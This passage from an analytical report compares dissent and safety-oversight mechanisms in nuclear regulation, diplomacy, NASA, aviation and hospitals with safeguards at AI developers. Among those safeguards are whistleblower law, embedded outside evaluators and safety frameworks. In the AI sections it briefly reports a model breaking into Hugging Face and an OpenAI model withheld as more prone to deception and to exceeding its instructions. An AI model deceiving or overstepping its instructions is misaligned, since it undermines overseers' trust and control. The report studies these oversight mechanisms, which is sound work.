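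Troy Pruett, a senior NRC manager, found the distinction much less satisfying. After one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded at the Palo Verde nuclear plant, the agency let the reactor run for up to 62 days with only the other, and Pruett objected. The review panel made 18 observations, many of which supported him, as Lochbaum recounts in *NRC's Decision Making* (2017). Staff had not followed guidance that set a limit of 14 days, and they had refused a very similar request from another plant. A majority of the panel still thought the approval was right, which Lochbaum, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, could not understand. Perhaps the majority thought the staff had justified a safe decision badly.

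People who have used the program disagree about it. The NRC (2014) surveyed 12 people who had filed differing professional opinions and still worked at the agency. Of the nine who answered, seven said the process had added value to the final decision, and six had received an award. The survey did not include anyone who had objected and then left in frustration.

### Reports of retaliation

In 2013, 75% of surveyed NRC staff who had used non-concurrence said they received poor performance reviews afterwards, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). POGO cites a 2016 survey in which 100% of respondents who had filed differing professional opinions reported negative consequences. But Lochbaum points out in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018) that every result in that survey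 was either 0% or 100%, so there may have been only one respondent.

The agency-wide surveys are more reliable, since nearly 80% of staff typically answered. In 2015, 68% said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation. An internal study found that there may have been about five reports of reprisal in three years. The survey measured fear of retaliation, not how often it happened, and many people can fear something that happens rarely. It is also hard to prove that a manager excluded someone from a project because they objected. But fear alone can stop people from objecting. In 2014, 18% of NRC staff worried that filing could affect their careers, and another 46% were unsure.

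### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department created its Dissent Channel during the Vietnam War, when leaders in Washington were not getting accurate information from the field. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2023), the chairperson of an employee forum objected to early versions of the procedure because they did not require the department to act on dissents. Under the rules POGO described in 2020, any US citizen directly employed by the department or the US Agency for International Development could send a message on foreign policy to the Secretary of State's policy planning staff. The sender would usually get a reply within 60 days, but the reply did not have to address the sender's argument.

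In most years, diplomats have sent only five to ten messages through the dissent channel. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service* reports a record 28 in 1977, under President Carter, whose administration encouraged dissent or at least did not stigmatize it. Diplomats sent five in one year under President Reagan, and many officers said they were afraid to use the channel. The leadership's attitude may explain much of this difference, though one prolific writer accounted for part of the 1977 total.

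Some dissent messages have had influence. In 2013 the diplomat David Holmes argued that the State Department's division of responsibility for Afghanistan and Pakistan was confusing, and leaders reconsidered it. Others received little response. Joseph Cassidy, who challenged the embassy's political strategy in Iraq, does not recall getting a formal reply. Long afterwards, he heard informally that his memo had merit but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks." Nobody outside the department can calculate a success rate, because it does not publish the messages or their results.

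The U.S. Department of State forbids retaliation, and anyone who retaliates is subject to disciplinary action under its *Foreign Affairs Manual*. Enforcement has been weak in the few public cases. In the 1990s the inspector general confirmed that Jean Kennedy Smith, the ambassador to Ireland, had retaliated against two subordinates who used the channel to oppose one of her decisions. The Secretary of State formally reprimanded her, but she kept her job. A manager can also seriously harm a career without openly punishing anyone, because diplomats depend on their reputations for promotion and have to leave if they are not promoted in time.

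### NASA's independent technical authority

In January 2003 a piece of foam hit the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers wanted images of the damage, but managers did not obtain them, and the shuttle broke apart on its return, killing seven astronauts. The board that investigated the accident recommended that NASA give control of technical requirements, and of any exceptions to them, to engineers who had separate funding from headquarters and no responsibility for cost or schedule.

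A program manager needs such engineers' agreement to depart from a requirement, so they do not have to persuade the manager to listen. If they refuse, the dispute goes up through both chains of command and can reach the head of NASA, with no fixed deadline for an answer. Their main protection is that the manager they are obstructing does not control their budget. NASA soon reorganized the system but kept the principle. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an NRC review, lists the separation of program and technical authority among NASA's best practices.

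The system was tested in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after the accident. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded a "no-go" because foam could still break off one part of the fuel tank. The head of NASA, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight went well, but one safe flight does not show that Griffin was right about the risk. The system did not give Scolese and O'Connor the final say, but it made their disagreement visible to NASA's leadership before launch, which the engineers had failed to do for Columbia.

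Other NASA employees can object through a broader process created after the same accident. The two sides write a joint document that states the facts they agree on and each side's position. The contested decision is usually put on hold, but managers can go ahead if they accept responsibility for the risk. Dissenters have taken at least two cases to the head of NASA. The agency has no central record of objections, so POGO could not establish how many there have been or how many succeeded.

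### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain, but the warning had not reached the pilots who died. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program to spread such warnings. Because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them, NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976.

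Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others can send reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts read the reports, remove the names and alert the FAA or others to urgent hazards. People who file reports are not entitled to a decision, and NASA cannot order a change.

Reporters also get limited immunity. If someone breaks a flight rule by accident and sends a report within ten days, the FAA may still record a violation but will not impose a fine or suspend a license. The immunity does not cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or a lack of competence, and it is not available to anyone with another violation in the previous five years. A pilot who reports a mistake is therefore usually safer than one who hides it. None of the other three designs gives people such a direct personal reason to speak up.

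That probably helps explain why this system has received about two million reports, while the NRC and the State Department receive a handful of objections a year. But the numbers are not really comparable, because most pilots who file are describing an event, often their own error, rather than opposing a superior's decision. There are also no reliable figures for the share of reports that led to a change or the number of accidents prevented.

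NASA built a similar system for its own staff after Challenger. People used it at least 808 times in 33 years, or about 25 times a year. At an AI developer, such a system would be best suited to reports of skipped tests and near misses. Anonymity would be harder to protect there, because if only two virologists worked at the developer, a manager could easily tell which one had reported a skipped virology test.

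### Why some channels change decisions

| Channel | Who may use it | Who must answer | Time limit | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC differing professional opinions | Employees and contractors | A senior manager, after an expert review | Target of 11 to 21 business days | Ban on reprisals; a manager can file for the objector |
| State Department Dissent Channel | Department and aid agency employees who are US citizens | Policy planning staff | Usually 60 days | Ban on reprisals |
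| NASA technical authority | Engineers and safety officials who hold the authority | The program manager, then higher officials | None fixed | Separate funding and chain of command |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Anyone involved in flight operations | Nobody | Ten days for the reporter to qualify for immunity | Removal of names; limited immunity |

POGO distinguishes channels that report dissent to leaders from those that must resolve it, such as the NRC's, and considers the second kind much more likely to produce identifiable changes. A manager who has to give reasons for a decision after independent experts have examined the objection cannot easily respond by restating the existing policy. Timing probably matters too. An objection is easier to accept before the decision is final, and NASA's practice of holding the decision prevents managers from getting their way just by moving quickly.

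But the programs that resolve disputes mostly handle technical questions. Experts can often agree on whether a generator meets a standard, but they have no comparable way to settle what the United States should do in Syria. This may explain part of the difference in results. A lab would face both kinds of dispute. A panel could decide whether a test was good enough to show that a model cannot help build a weapon. It would struggle to resolve an objection that the company should not be racing its competitors at all, and staff who raised one might reasonably feel that they had only put it on record.

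Harrison found broad agreement among the people he interviewed that the NRC would keep its programs even if they never changed a decision, because staff deserve a formal hearing. People who had filed objections were mainly concerned with whether the process worked, and those who had to decide them with the time it took. A hearing shows respect, but it may not bring relief to someone whose objection is rejected. Thomas Boyatt, a diplomat who objected to US policy on Cyprus in 1974, kept his dissent inside the department and later wrote that he had been "haunted by that decision since."

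### Support programs in hospitals

Hospitals have tried to help staff left with that kind of burden. In an ethics consultation, a specialist or small team meets the people involved in a difficult case and helps them reach a decision. In moral case deliberation, a trained facilitator leads colleagues through a structured discussion of a case one of them has experienced. In Schwartz Rounds, which began in Boston in the 1990s, a few staff members tell a larger group how their work has affected them emotionally, and the group does not try to solve the problem.

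Ethics consultation has some of the strongest evidence. In *Effect of Ethics Consultations on Nonbeneficial Life-Sustaining Treatments in the Intensive Care Setting*, Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues (2003) randomly assigned 551 patients involved in treatment conflicts at seven US hospitals to be offered a consultation or receive usual care. Consultations did not change how many patients died. But among patients who died in the hospital, those in the consultation group spent about three fewer days there and about a day and a half less in intensive care. Of the doctors, nurses, patients and relatives who were asked, 87% found the consultations helpful.

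Treatment that only prolongs dying is a common cause of moral distress in nurses, so the consultations may have reduced one cause of it. The trial did not measure moral distress or whether nurses stayed in their jobs.

In the best-known evaluation of Schwartz Rounds, Jill Maben and colleagues (2018) followed employees of several English health organizations for about eight months. The share with poor psychological well-being fell from 25% to 12% among regular attendees, but only from 37% to 34% among those who did not attend. The result is encouraging, but people chose whether to attend, and the two groups already differed at the start. The evaluation found no similar improvement in how engaged staff felt with their work.

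Most of the evidence on moral case deliberation is about how participants felt and worked together. In a 2018 review, *Impact of Moral Case Deliberation in Healthcare Settings*, Maaike Haan and colleagues found that participants often reported understanding their colleagues better. There was little evidence of concrete improvements in patient care, and most of it came from participants' own reports.

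An ethics course may not reduce staff distress, even if staff like it. *Developing Ethical Competence in Health Care Organizations* (Sofia Kälvemark Sporrong and colleagues, 2007) compared Swedish health workers who took an ethics program with others who did not. Participants were positive about the program, but their moral distress did not change significantly. The researchers suggested that the program might have been too short or the questionnaire unsuitable. A simpler explanation is that, as Jameton argued, distressed nurses lack power, and a course cannot give them that.

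Almost none of this research measures turnover. A hospital therefore cannot conclude from it that a support program will keep staff from leaving.

### Helping the employee and leaving the decision alone

Critics object that such programs treat a problem with the organization as a weakness in its employees. A nurse distressed by short staffing gets an hour to talk about her feelings, but her ward remains short-staffed. The hospital can also cite the program as proof that it takes distress seriously. If a lab offered counseling to a researcher whose managers kept cutting her testing time, she could fairly make the same complaint.

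Research on burnout gives the critics some support, though burnout is not the same as moral distress. *Controlled Interventions to Reduce Burnout in Physicians* (Panagioti et al., 2017) combined 20 comparisons from controlled studies. Programs aimed at individual doctors, such as mindfulness training, reduced burnout by 0.18 of a standard deviation. Organizational changes, such as different schedules or lighter workloads, reduced it by 0.45, although neither effect is large.

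Defenders of support programs reply that staff need help now, while a hospital may take years to hire enough nurses. Organizational changes also can't remove some distress, such as what staff feel when a patient dies after a sound decision. And a group discussion may show ten people that they have the same problem, and together they have a better chance of changing it than one person complaining.

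The case for staff support groups is stronger if somebody has to act on what they find. Ann Hamric and Elizabeth Epstein, whose crescendo model describes how moral distress builds up, helped develop a moral distress consultation service at the University of Virginia. Its consultants meet troubled staff, look for causes in the case, the unit and the wider hospital, and help staff plan what to do. This gives staff both support and a way to raise concerns. A consultant at an AI lab could do the same for a researcher troubled by a testing schedule, but only if executives agreed to respond to the resulting plan.

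### Can talking about values replace acting on them?

Talking about one's values may ease discomfort even when nothing else changes. In *Dissonance Processes as Self-Affirmation* (1983), Claude Steele and Thomas Liu asked students to write essays that contradicted their own views. People who do this often shift their views toward what they have written, supposedly because the inconsistency makes them uncomfortable. Students who had a chance to affirm a value important to them after writing the essay did not shift their views. Steele and Liu concluded that affirming the value had restored the students' sense of being good people, so they no longer needed to resolve the inconsistency.

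Suppose a safety researcher signs a report that she thinks is too reassuring, then attends a discussion of why her team cares about safety. She may feel better about herself and so have less need to persuade herself that the report was fine, which would protect her from drift. But she may also lose the discomfort that would have made her correct the report.

Neither effect is certain. The essay method that Steele and Liu used has fared poorly in replication. In a 2024 study by 39 laboratories, David Vaidis and colleagues found that students' views moved toward their essays, but having a free choice about writing them made no difference, contrary to the standard theory. Nobody has shown that discussions of values make hospital staff or AI researchers less likely to object.

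A lab could test this by letting some teams start such discussions earlier than others, in random order. It would need to record how distressed staff felt, how many objections they filed, how many reports they corrected, and how often a manager changed a decision as a result. If distress fell while the other measures stayed the same, the discussions would have made the work easier to bear without changing it. If objections fell too, the lab would have to check whether its decisions had improved or its staff had stopped challenging them.

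## Safeguards now in place at AI developers

Safety staff at AI developers have more formal protection than they did in early 2024. California law protects some of them from being fired for reporting dangers, outside evaluators work in two developers' offices, and OpenAI has shelved a finished model over safety. Most of these safeguards resemble designs with a track record in other industries, but they often lack a feature that seemed to matter there. No published evaluation shows that any of them prevents drift among lab staff.

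### Leaving and speaking

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Vox reported that month that people who refused could lose vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign and expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth.

Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and had Altman's signature. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released most of them from the promise not to criticize it. For departures from OpenAI before then, a former employee's silence is weak evidence of contentment.

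Anthropic had used similar language in some severance agreements. In July 2024 it said it would not enforce those terms against anyone raising safety concerns, and in October it promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* not to use such terms to discourage public criticism on safety. The October version of the policy also let staff report suspected breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the report was about that officer. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024 as well, with an anonymous hotline and a ban on retaliation. Google's general code of conduct also forbids retaliation, but Google did not write it with catastrophic AI risk in mind.

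The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also forbids retaliation, yet many of its staff still feared for their careers. The law gives researchers firmer protection, but only for certain disclosures.

| Law | Who it covers | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate or fix the problem |
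| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer or a public authority, and the public in limited cases |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill introduced in May 2025 | Current and former employees and contractors | Security lapses, breaches of federal law, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal authorities, Congress or the employer |

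SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If a developer skips a test that its framework requires, a safety researcher can report this as a breach of the law without having to prove that the model is dangerous. The developer must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief its directors every quarter. If a researcher shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

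SB 53 defines a covered employee narrowly. The biologist who assesses weapons risk would qualify, but a researcher who trains models, as Jacob Coxon did, probably would not. An older California law protects any employee who reports lawbreaking to the authorities. SB 53 also does not list journalists or outside evaluators among the people a covered employee may tell, so OpenAI's staff cannot rely on it when they talk to METR, whoever is right about the company's October dismissals. A monthly update is also less than the expert review and reasoned decision that the nuclear regulator provides.

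EU law covers more people but few frontier safety researchers, since most safety staff at OpenAI and Anthropic work in the United States and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Existing US securities law may matter more. It prohibits companies from stopping employees from reporting to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and in July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the commission that OpenAI's agreements had violated this rule. Once a developer lists its shares, federal law will also protect employees who report fraud against shareholders. Such fraud could include a safety claim that the company knows is false.

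### Outside evaluators in the building

Outside testers used to work mainly with models close to release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers had received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing models close to release is too late. Apollo, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development.

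In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and cited bank supervision as a precedent. Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices.

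OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in November. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Transluce likewise states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The table compares three of the arrangements.

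| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Agreed models, training data and records | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts; OpenAI decides on anything more |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, with a larger study intended for early 2027 |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports | Own report, but nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
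| Redaction | Anthropic may remove sensitive information | OpenAI may remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI may ask to remove non-public information; a board committee receives the full text |

OpenAI's pilots end on fixed dates, so it can end the outside scrutiny by not renewing them. Anthropic's commitment is longer but voluntary. Before the October terms appeared, Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also thinks METR would fail the independence rules for accountants, because some of its staff have close social ties to lab employees and it works from a research center that hosts some of them. Both criticisms are fair, but legal authority would not be enough by itself. Bank examiners in New York had it, and their own colleagues described them as deferential.

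In its first large report under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. Because METR had kept the right to describe the redactions, readers know how much of the case they cannot check. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, noted almost no redactions that mattered to its conclusions. The two exercises addressed different questions, but deeper access may bring heavier redaction, since insiders see more that a competitor would want.

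The rule on conversations with staff matters most for dissent. Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*) quotes Apollo as saying that it cannot publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose a researcher tells Apollo that her team skipped a test. If no record shows this, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm it before publishing. OpenAI then learns that somebody talked, and in a small team it could probably guess who. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstanding, but it may also make staff less candid with Apollo, which is best placed to hear their concerns.

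In these arrangements, AI developers choose their evaluators, whereas plants under the Gujarat audit reform could neither choose nor dismiss their auditors. OpenAI must also approve the individual staff whom Transluce sends. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, and Anthropic says evaluators should not hold its equity, so evaluators have a smaller financial stake than auditors did under Gujarat's old system. But evaluators need access to do their work, and a developer can withhold it next time. Goodfire's position is more ambiguous because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

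### Safety frameworks and exceptions

OpenAI wrote most of its Preparedness Framework in 2023, revised it in April 2025, and announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting it again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had found that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. It also admitted that it had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated that model's abilities.

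Because of the threshold, OpenAI paused about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for deployment and put its largest training run on hold. It also made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% more computing. In September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical level and therefore needed stronger safeguards. These changes made the rules stricter, unlike the invented example in which a 20% limit drifted to 35%. But a company that rewrites a rule the first time it applies could also loosen it, so outsiders will need to compare the new text with the old. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. OpenAI had not yet made that a formal rule.

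OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its separate document for California and the EU, commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and names nobody who may approve an exception. However, deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is partly a "holistic judgment," so executives who wanted to release a borderline model could judge the risk acceptable and would not need an exception. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer usually make that judgment. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework left internal councils to approve the company's response to a dangerous ability.

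OpenAI must publish material changes to the governance document, with reasons, within 30 days after making them. This is better than not disclosing them, but it does not meet the standard suggested earlier, under which a lab would announce a new limit before anyone knew the next model's score. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it must also record the foreseeable circumstances in which its justification would no longer hold. This provision is closer to the written conditions that an individual researcher might set for leaving. An evaluator with access to those records could check whether anyone acted on them.

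In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Shortly before the release, however, it had narrowed the security requirements for those safeguards so that they no longer included stopping certain sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

In the most visible recent case of restraint, OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026). The release had been due in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had been more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions while pursuing a task. The decision shows that an unfavorable result from a safety team can stop a launch,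 even at a company preparing to sell shares.

OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is limited evidence that a written rule constrained anyone. The thresholds in the Preparedness Framework concern what a model can do, but this model failed because of how it behaved. Executives with the discretion to stop a launch could also let it proceed. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

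### Boards, founders and the trust

Two legal structures are meant to keep shareholders' interests out of safety decisions at OpenAI. When the company restructured, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows the restructuring, considers the most important to be a requirement that directors weigh only the company's mission, not stockholders' profits, in safety and security decisions. A board safety committee, which OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) described as independent, oversees these decisions. The requirement applies to directors, but the employees who give them evidence still own shares.

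Anthropic relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. According to Fortune's account of the company's October 2026 filing to go public, the trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. A company owned by the seven cofounders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The cofounders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

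Public shareholders will therefore find it hard to force a release that the founders oppose. But shareholders also cannot correct the founders' judgment if it gradually worsens, which leaves the trust as the main check. Like NASA's independent engineers, the trustees have less of a stake in the schedule. However, a NASA program needed those engineers' agreement before it could depart from a technical requirement, whereas the trustees usually learn of a release decision after it has been made.

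### Reorganized safety teams

OpenAI has repeatedly broken up or rearranged its safety teams. When it dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, it said it was integrating the work more deeply into its research. It disbanded Miles Brundage's advisory team that October. In February 2026 it disbanded a small team that explained its mission to employees and the public, calling this a routine reorganization.

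In the latest case, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026, and that the company called this streamlining before it sold shares to the public. An OpenAI spokesperson disputed the report in an update to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), saying that the team still existed and that research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The newspaper and OpenAI agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for particular risks.

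This arrangement could improve safety work, because specialists who sit with the people building a model may find problems sooner and get them fixed more easily. It could also weaken dissent, because objecting takes more courage when a researcher's manager has a launch to deliver. The interviews with AI ethics workers showed that reorganizations often broke the personal relationships on which their influence depended. After losing the shuttle Columbia, NASA took the opposite approach and gave its technical authorities separate funding. Outsiders would learn more from knowing who sets the budgets and decides the promotions of OpenAI's safety staff than from knowing whether a team has kept its name.

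### Designs compared

The evidence in the table comes from other industries, and nobody has tested these designs on lab safety staff.

| Design | Mechanism addressed | Evidence elsewhere | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for people who speak or leave | Fear of retaliation or lost equity | Nuclear staff feared reprisals despite a ban; pilots report often under limited immunity | Exit terms withdrawn; hotline; SB 53 | Promise not to silence safety criticism; anonymous reports; SB 53 | Google's general code; SB 53 for covered staff in California | Clear protection for talking to outside evaluators |
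| Objections that someone must answer | Distress at being ignored | Some nuclear objections changed decisions; no controlled test | Advisory group that leaders can overrule | Colleagues criticize draft risk reports | Review by internal councils | Independent panel, written reasons and a deadline |
| Independent assessors | Financial stake; biased reading of results | Gujarat reforms cut false reports by about 80% | Four limited pilots | Six METR staff with broad access | Google joined METR's early 2026 pilot | Random assignment, pooled payment and a right to stay |
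| Written limits | Gradual movement of standards | NASA's shuttle losses show the danger; no trial of the remedy | Framework being rewritten | Policy revised several times in 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework | Outside approval of changes; comparison with old limits |
| Authority separate from the product side | Deadlines and competition | NASA's engineers put their objections on record but could be overruled | Board committee can delay a release | Trust elects most of the board | Internal councils | Separate budgets and promotions for safety staff |
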